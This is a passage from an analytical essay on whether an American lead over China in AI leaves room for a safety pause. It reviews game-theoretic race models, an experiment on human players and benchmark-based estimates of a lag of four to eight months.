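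This argument doesn't count the time a developer might gain by racing ahead and then stopping, the strategy Aschenbrenner has in mind. Suppose a leader would take 24 months at normal speed to build a model too dangerous to use with existing safety methods. A rival is six months behind and moves at the same speed. When the leader reaches the dangerous level, it halts all capability research until the rival reaches it too.

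| What happens | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to normal speed | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader goes 50% faster | Month 16 | Month 30 | 14 months |
| Leader goes 50% faster, rival 25% faster | Month 16 | Month 24 | 8 months |
| Both go 50% faster | Month 16 | Month 20 | 4 months |
| Controls slow the rival by a quarter | Month 24 | Month 40 | 16 months |
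| Controls slow the rival by a quarter, and the leader slows by a quarter | Month 32 | Month 40 | 8 months |

If the rival doesn't react, a leader that goes 50 percent faster has eight fewer months before it arrives and eight more afterward. The total stays at 30 months because it depends only on when the rival arrives. Slowing the rival therefore adds time for safety, while racing only moves some of that time to a later stage.

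The strategy has to gain a month of lead for every month it loses, unless later months are worth more than earlier ones. If the rival speeds up by a quarter in response, the leader loses eight months to gain two, so the strategy breaks even only if each month at the end is worth at least four earlier ones. If the rival speeds up by more than about 36 percent, the leader gets a shorter halt than if it had never hurried.

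Spillover makes the trade worse even if the rival makes no extra effort, because a faster leader gives the rival more to copy. In Gan's model, with the figures used above, a leader developing at normal speed could halt for 12 months. Going 50 percent faster would lengthen the halt to just under 15 months, but the leader would still lose eight months on the way.

For technical research, the months just before AI reaches a dangerous level are probably worth more than earlier ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment, but describes current models as an almost endless source of insight. For passing laws or negotiating a treaty, early months are at least as useful as late ones.

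### How the rival might react

Slowing China with chip controls avoids the risks of rushing but may provoke China. Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. This hostile statement doesn't show that China sped up its research. It also didn't prevent all cooperation, since the White House took steps the same month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

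In a LessWrong post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz argues that an open American drive for dominance might lead China to start a matching project, much as the American atomic bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own. If China thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it might strike first. Situational Awareness concedes in a footnote that countries will have a big incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before it pulls irreversibly ahead. Yet Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning, and by then much of that danger would already have passed or materialised.

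The usual reply is that China will race whatever the United States does. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. Mateusz answers that wanting to lead an industry is different from seeking world domination. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to human-level AI under way, citing low government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the number of openly released models. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private, which weakens the last piece of evidence.

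Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticize the prisoner's dilemma model of the race and end with different payoffs. Each side gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone, so each does best by copying the other. On these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back too is more than one in three, although they warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. They also think that when a country races, its rival becomes more likely to race. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

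### What would get the lead spent

People who want a long lead seldom explain how they would use it. Mateusz finds that most recommendations go no further than getting powerful AI before the rival does. A promise to stop in two years is easier to make than to keep, because the rival will still be there and the next model will still look valuable. A government that has spent two years treating speed as a matter of survival may also find it harder to stop than it would have at the start.

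A lead over China is also national, while each company decides whether to halt its own research. If the United States were 24 months ahead of China but its leading company were one month ahead of the next American one, that company could pause for one month before a domestic competitor caught up. Only a rule or agreement covering all the American companies would let any of them use the other 23 months.

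A believable commitment would therefore have to specify which capability or warning sign triggers a halt and how long the halt lasts. It would also have to bind every domestic competitor and let outsiders check that each had complied. Neither *Situational Awareness* nor Anthropic's *2028* contains such a commitment. Amodei's later proposals include some of these elements. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access, and legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

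Slowing down now also means that less of the leader's caution depends on a promise to stop later. In the last two rows of the table, the leader has 40 months before the rival arrives. If it works at full speed, 16 of those months depend on its keeping that promise. If it slows by a quarter, only eight do, because it has already used the other eight by working more slowly. The drawback is that it spends those eight months studying weaker models.

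## What game theory says about leads and caution

Whether a leader can stop without losing its lead depends on how its rival would respond. Game theorists try to predict that response from what each side wants. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known game-theoretic model of an AI race. The model supports the claim that a narrow lead leaves little room for caution, and it includes a formula for how much. Several models from 2026 drop some of its assumptions and lead to different conclusions.

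### How much safety a lead buys

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

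Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is Δ ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be just under s − Δ, the chance that its own AI is safe. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It will therefore undercut the leader when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means when s > Δ/e.

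The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to undercut it, which is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at or below this level, winning doesn't compensate the second team for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so there is a 75 percent chance of disaster. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety level to 0.05. The expected value to it would then be 0.05, the same as from letting the leader win (0.25 × (1 − 0.8)). Halving the enmity to 0.4 would let the leader choose a safety level of 0.5, as would doubling the lead.

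An enmity of 1 corresponds to the premise that a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control of AI. The leader's safety then equals its lead, Δ, so it can give up at most that much score for caution. At any lower enmity, it can give up more than its lead. In the example with an enmity of 0.4, the leader gives up 0.5 points of score for safety although it is only 0.2 ahead. The rival could win by taking no precautions, but it doesn't want to win at that much risk of disaster.

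The formula also assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduces capability by k units instead, the same reasoning gives a safety level of Δ/(ke). A smaller k is therefore another substitute for a longer lead. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.8 and a k of 0.25, the leader can be completely safe.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. They compare three cases, which differ in what the teams know before they choose. With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

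| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because teams that don't know how close the race is can't react to it, so they all choose the same safety level, whatever the actual lead. When everyone knows the positions, a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Whether full information is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability depends on the conditions. It can be less dangerous if enmity is low and capabilities differ little.

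Adding teams raises the risk mainly because it shrinks the leader's margin. With full information, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the range of capability when there are two teams, and a sixth when there are five. One exception is when teams differ greatly in capability and each knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

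The finding about information is easy to misapply to AI companies. Each team in the model chooses its precautions once, at the same time as the others, so no team can respond when a rival slows down. A team that knows a rival's position learns only how close the race is.

### Firms that can see each other slow down

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model with a rising safety threshold, firms can respond by changing their speed at any moment to anything between zero (a complete pause) and one (racing). The threshold rises at a constant speed g, also between zero and one. There is no finishing line. A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a smaller proportion β for each unit of its rival's.

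Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, the follower races and the leader eventually waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. Once the firms are level and the threshold has reached them, they advance with it at speed g.

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race away from the threshold:

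- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both profiles are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

These cutoffs come from comparing the danger with the profit from extra capability. A racing firm gains 1 − g more units of capability per unit of time than a pacing one. If both firms race, each extra unit raises profits by only α − β, because the rival advances too. If the danger doesn't outweigh that gain, the firms have no reason to want joint restraint. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up the full α in profit on each unit. If the danger outweighs α, a firm benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

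Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case where one firm has a small lead and stands exactly at the safety threshold. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. If the leader expects its rival to pace after catching up, it slows down, the rival draws level, and they continue together safely. If it expects the rival to race forever, it races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, a difference of about 1.5 percent. The lead is equally small in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

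In this model, greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms each make restraint easier to sustain, while delay makes it harder. If the firms are already far above the threshold, the lost growth and continued exposure to danger outweigh the benefit of waiting for safety to catch up, so the leader races forever even in the pacing profile. A leader that puts off its pause may therefore reach a point where it no longer wants to pause.

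### Secret models and slow news

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for secret internal models, which a rival first sees when the firm deploys them, some time after building them. If this lag has length L, a firm that secretly races throughout it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react.

If the danger is high enough, pacing holds however long the lag is. At intermediate levels of danger, it holds only up to a maximum lag, which depends heavily on the danger. With the numbers from the example above, the maximum is 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could help by revealing internal progress sooner.

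Publicity is therefore dangerous in the earlier model, where it shows a leader how thin its lead is. In this model it helps by letting a firm punish a rival that defects, which discourages defection.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each firm can stop only once and permanently, and the danger comes only from pushing the technology further. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then won't find it worth the risk to continue alone.

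If the news travels too slowly, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. In the worked example, the delay must average more than 15 units of time for this to happen, while two firms that keep racing can expect a disaster after only one unit.

Distrust is more of a problem. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that will soon find out is tempted to wait, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In the same example, with about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, the firms can agree to stop together if news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average. They can't if news is faster, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than about 0.56 units.

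### Why companies hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also by Gan, separates the motives for racing and estimates their size. In its model, three equally capable companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. Going slower gives safety research more time, and a disaster caused by any company ruins all three. A company that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize.

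In Gan's baseline, a month's delay lowers a company's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, with 0.25 points due to waiting longer for the money and 2.5 to worse odds of winning. Slowing down also makes a disaster less likely, but each of the three companies causes only a third of the danger. A company therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would raise their chance of survival by roughly 8 percent. If a rule slowed all three equally, their odds of winning would not change, and a 0.25 percent gain in survival would be enough to justify the delay.

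| | Time to AI that surpasses human experts | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each company already has to count all the danger its research causes, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average across the two orders is 65 percent when the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent when that risk is 25 percent.

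Nobody has measured how strongly the prize depends on speed. Gan assumes that racing companies use half their compute for capability research, and sets that dependence just high enough to explain this choice. The percentages therefore describe the incentives companies would need to race that hard.

In the model, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. By the same formula, a one-month lead raises its chance from 33.3 percent to only 35. A leader that gave up that month would lose less than two percentage points, with no sudden drop when the lead reached zero. The companies in the model race even when none of them has a lead, because each wants to get ahead and ignores most of the danger it creates.

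Restraint by one company accomplishes much less than a common rule. If one company nearly stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent. Forcing all three companies to spend a quarter of their compute on safety lowers the chance only to 54 percent, because they respond by racing faster.

If companies published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's models, so each would bear the full danger it created. Gan points out that in practice publication is delayed, leaves out private research and also reaches foreign rivals. Still, the result complicates strategies that aim to widen a lead by stopping spillover, because spillover shortens the time a leader can pause but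 also gives companies less reason to race.

### When two states would both stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races to superintelligence runs a 15 percent risk of losing control of it. Pausing is slower but completely safe, and a state that pauses can still win. The paper's "moratorium" is therefore closer to very careful development than to a ban.

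A safe victory is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a rival's safe victory is worth 0 and a loss of control is worth −C. A C of 2 means that the drop from defeat to disaster is twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat. The better-placed state usually wins but not always, and racing adds 0.15 to a state's position. The paper's formulas give these thresholds in the case where the outcome depends most sharply on position:

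| Leader's advantage | Follower will join a pause if C is at least | Leader will pause against a racing rival if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column matches the usual argument that a longer lead makes it easier for a state to pause alone. The middle column shows that a longer lead makes a joint pause harder. A follower that is far behind will probably lose unless it races, so it must fear disaster more before it will agree to stop. A joint pause requires the least fear when the two states are level, but it also requires trust. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each of two level states will do what it expects the other to do.

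Racing is the only stable outcome when C is below both numbers in a row. Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when the states are nearly level, but by their formulas the worst case is a modest lead of about 0.13. At that lead, the follower has a lot to gain by racing and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause alone, so both states will race unless C is above about 3.1.

Roussel and colleagues present their treatment of disaster as an advance on the earlier model because C can exceed the value of winning. But rescaling the payoffs turns C back into enmity. If disaster is worth 0 and victory 1, a rival's victory is worth C / (1 + C), which makes the enmity 1 / (1 + C). A C of 1.6 therefore equals an enmity of about 0.4, and a growing fear of losing control has the same effect as fading hostility towards the rival. The paper cites opinion polls and safety summits as signs that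 C is rising, but these show concern about AI, not how governments compare disaster with defeat.

Both states must also be able to detect cheating. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each side, an open race 1, and a successful secret advance 3.2. With these payoffs, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. But there is less time to catch a cheat when the rivals are closely matched, because the follower could catch up sooner. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

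If the two sides are level, any secret progress puts the side that cheats ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. With Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs, the two sides can't sustain an agreement if six months of secret full-speed progress is enough for lasting superiority. If lasting superiority takes 12 months of such progress, they can sustain an agreement for about a year. Level rivals have the most to gain from a joint pause but also find it hardest to police.

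### Which assumptions forbid caution

| | What getting ahead brings | What safety costs | What players know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Victory, worth more the greater the enmity | One unit of capability for each unit of safety | Nothing, their own position or everyone's, before a single choice |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing model | Higher profits, but no final victory | Growth lost by waiting for the safety threshold | Each other's progress, immediately or after a lag |
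| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Better odds of a prize | Later arrival | No leads to observe, since the companies start level |
| Roussel and colleagues | Better odds of victory | 0.15 of position | The gap, but not who will win |

A thin lead rules out caution when several of these assumptions hold together. Losing must be nearly as bad as disaster, safety measures must slow the leader a lot, the leader must know that its lead is thin, and its rival must be unable or unwilling to be cautious in return. Whether being first by a few months brings lasting power is a question for growth theory and history. But even if it does, the leader in the first model can be completely safe with a lead of 0.2 if its safety tax is low enough.

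The ability to respond to a rival's moves matters most for a leader deciding whether to stop. Teams that choose only once have to assume the worst about a close rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that observe each other can slow down together even when neither is ahead, if the danger is great enough and they start early enough. The model also has an equilibrium in which they race, so restraint is possible but not guaranteed.

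All four models assume that a disaster would ruin everyone, but this doesn't always encourage restraint. In the first model, a follower that expects the leader to cause a disaster has little to lose by taking even more risk. If a disaster instead hurt only the winner and left the follower no worse off than losing without one, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, given a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8. A shared danger does encourage restraint when firms can respond to each other, because a firm that sees its rival stop can remove the rest of the danger by stopping too.

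Other researchers assume that the danger falls only on those who take the risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only players who skip precautions risk a disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar game on 338 people. In each round, players in pairs chose a safe or an unsafe step forward. The unsafe step was 50 percent longer and paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

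The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players took unsafe steps about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence that a lead makes people more careful is weaker than the evidence that they respond to what their opponents do. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, those who were further ahead were less likely to take a risk, but the result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. It also didn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The finding that players respond to their opponents fits the models in which firms watch each other. But because each player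 risked only their own setback, the experiment can't show whether people would hold back from a danger that threatened both players.

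## How large the lead is when measured

Analysts estimate a lead in months from the test scores that developers publish, because they can't observe it directly. They usually take the score of the follower's best model, find when the leader first had a model that good, and count the months between the two models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies this method to its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 7 April 2026 and scores 149.9. On this comparison, China was eight months behind.

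Thirteen days later another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. The first American model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, so China now appeared to be only five months behind. The measured lag fell by three months in a fortnight without China really gaining that much, because American scores rise in steps and a Chinese model that scores just above a step suddenly looks much closer. The lag then grows by a day every day until China has a better model.

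Epoch reduces this problem by repeating the calculation for every day and averaging the results. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal and starts counting when an American model first clearly beats the best Chinese score. By that rule, GLM-5.1 was also less than five months behind, because no American model clearly beat its score before Gemini 3 Pro. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4's March 2023 score.

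Another way to measure the lead is to divide the gap in points by the rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, a gap of eight points equals about seven months. Models without this ability have improved by six points a year, a pace at which the same gap would equal 16 months.

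### Current estimates

Epoch AI's figures for January to May 2026 compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Open models were four months behind on average under a generous rule, which counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5 percent of re-estimates of the scores. When the open model needed a higher score outright, the average lag was six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, or about seven months at 14 points a year.

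The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a higher estimate in May 2026. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI assumed that a model answers a question correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty, and found the values that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

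*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, with that of older closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. Based on these results and similar ones for DeepSeek V4, the institute estimates the lag at four to seven months.

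In July 2026 Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind and probably six. In August the AI Futures Project gave its range of four to eight months. In October the American think tank SCSP, in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, put Kimi K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. That five-point gap equals a little over four months at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year.

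| Estimate | Period | Basis | Chinese or open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Capabilities Index, US and China | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Capabilities Index, closed and open models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some of them private | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Hacking tests | 4–7 months |
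| thezvi | July 2026 | Judgement about Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 months |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Judgement | 4–8 months |
| SCSP | October 2026 | Two index scores, converted at 14 points a year | About 4 months |

A lead of four to eight months is a fair summary of the measurements. CAISI's figure deserves extra weight because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, but the figure predates Kimi K3, which probably moved the gap towards the lower half of that range.

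The gap has narrowed on some measures and widened on others. On hacking, the lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, then fell to four to seven. On Epoch's index, open models were three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025 and slightly further behind in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's range was three to six months in 2025 and has since risen to four to eight. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months in late 2025, after two years of narrowing.

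### Why some estimates are much lower

Some observers concluded from Kimi K3 that the American lead had nearly disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggests that the six-to-12-month lead American leaders had relied on may have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute puts the gap at weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

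Measuring by release dates can give a figure that low. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 above GPT-5.5 and below Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so China was about five weeks behind the first generally available American model to beat Kimi K3. But Anthropic had another very strong model, Mythos Preview, in April. If Mythos Preview would also have beaten Kimi K3, the lag was about three months, and longer if Anthropic had the model internally before April.

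Commenters had the same dispute over Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from Moonshot. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a 2026 forum post, puts the gap at under two months because Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index in April and Opus 4.6, from February, scored 53. A reply points out that Anthropic had Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot probably released its model within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and estimates the true gap at about six months. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Kimi K2.6, so the gap is five months even without counting internal models.

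The measured lead depends as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Its results differ from CAISI's partly because of saturation, which occurs when the best models answer nearly everything correctly and a test can no longer separate them. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44.

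Developers can also tune models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public and private benchmarks, finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That is about the difference between Epoch's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight, although the two methods differ in other ways. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap. Testers often use outside companies to host Chinese models so that the developers never see the questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek V4 itself, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup.

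Distillation may make a model look better on tests than it is in general, because the copied answers cover only some skills. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 ranked first, ahead of Fable 5, in a ranking based on people's votes on web page code. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

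According to The Decoder, the hacking results support the allegation that Moonshot distilled American models. But uneven scores are weak evidence of distillation, because a developer could also get them by concentrating on web pages. SCSP reports that Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, but concedes that benchmark data can't separate the effect of copying from China's own engineering progress.

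The smallest figures for the lead are percentage differences in test scores. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index reported that the American lead had shrunk to 2.7 percent by March 2026 and called the gap effectively closed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent in October. But a small percentage difference in scores can still be a substantial lag in time. Kimi K3's score of 158 is also only 3 percent below Fable 5's 163, and that difference represents about four months of progress.

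If Chinese companies keep their best models private, as Anthropic says they have begun to do, comparisons with open models will overstate the American lead. This had made little difference by April 2026, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, slightly below the open Kimi K2.6.

None of these tests directly measures how much a model speeds up AI research, which matters most in the race scenarios. Hard programming tasks are the nearest substitute. On CAISI's private programming test, DeepSeek V4 did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model.

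### The gap between American companies

American companies are much closer to one another than to China. First place on Epoch's index changed hands repeatedly between November 2025 and June 2026:

| Date | New leader | Score | Time until another company took first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 days |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 70 days |
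| 19 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 days |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 96 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | not given |

A day-by-day calculation like Epoch's, but without the allowance for near-ties, puts the second company about a month behind the first on average from November to June. The lag was sometimes longer, given OpenAI's 96 days in front, and sometimes close to zero, as on 5 February, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models within a point of each other.

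These scores cover only released models, so they may not even show which company is ahead. OpenAI led the public ranking from March to June, but Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least part of that time. The company ranked first can't be sure it has a lead it could use to pause, because the company ranked second may be ahead without knowing it.

This weakens the argument that China makes a pause impossible. With gaps this small, a company that halted capability research on its own would probably lose first place to an American competitor within weeks, long before a Chinese company caught up. Congress could remove that obstacle by making OpenAI, Google and Anthropic stop together. They could then use their longer lead over China to pause.

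The table also shows that companies can recover from falling behind. Google lost first place in December, regained it in February and lost it again two weeks later. At the current speed of progress, at least, being a few weeks late has not put a leading company out of the race.

### What could move the gap

The United States has roughly nine to 11 times as much AI compute as China by the estimates that Parrack and Anthropic use, but China lags by only a few months. One reason is that matching an old score takes much less compute than setting it. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, although it calls that figure speculative. Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴, less than one-eightieth of that estimate, to train Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six and a half months later. Better algorithms, copying and differences in efficiency between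 the companies could all have contributed.

China is nonetheless short of chips. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions days after launching Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to meet demand. A developer in that position has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build the model, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed this.

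In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to remote access, requiring data centres to have an American licence to supply Chinese companies with significant amounts of computing power from advanced chips. That week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

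Moonshot is particularly exposed to US chip curbs because it rents its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It normally releases a major model about every six months and now expects that gap to double, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

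Longer intervals between releases widen the measured lag even if each new model is as close to the American frontier as the last. Suppose that Moonshot is five months behind whenever it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before each new release and averages eight. At 12 months, the lag grows to 17 and averages 11. The national gap would widen less, because another Chinese company could release a better model in the meantime. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, which is plausible on these figures. But the reports of delays come from unnamed sources and concern plans, and Chinese companies may find other chips or other ways to rent them.

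Stronger barriers to distillation could widen the gap too. Copying can begin quickly. SCSP cites a report that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year's catch-up time also depends on copying.

### How the scenarios compare

The United States' measured lead over China is longer than the two months in *AI 2027*, where China has stolen its rival's model, but much shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The United States would have to add at least four months to its current lead to reach 12 months. Among American companies, the measured gap is about a month, which is close to the gap in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario and well below the three to nine months in *AI 2027*.

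Comparing leads in months can mislead, though, because scenarios assume that progress will speed up. thezvi writes of Kimi K3 that China is fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". In *AI 2027*, the two-month lead of August 2027 equals about 35 months of ordinary progress in algorithms, or about 18 months of overall progress if compute grows at its normal pace. At 14 points a year, OpenBrain would be roughly 22 points ahead of its Chinese rival on Epoch's index. That is almost three times the eight-point gap between closed and open models in early 2026, even though the fictional lead is shorter in months.

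## Estimates of what a pause costs

People use "pause" for several different actions, and estimates of how much these would shorten the United States' lead over China range from two or three days to the entire lead. If each month of pausing shortened the lead by a month, the United States could pause for four to eight months before China caught up.

### Four things a developer can stop

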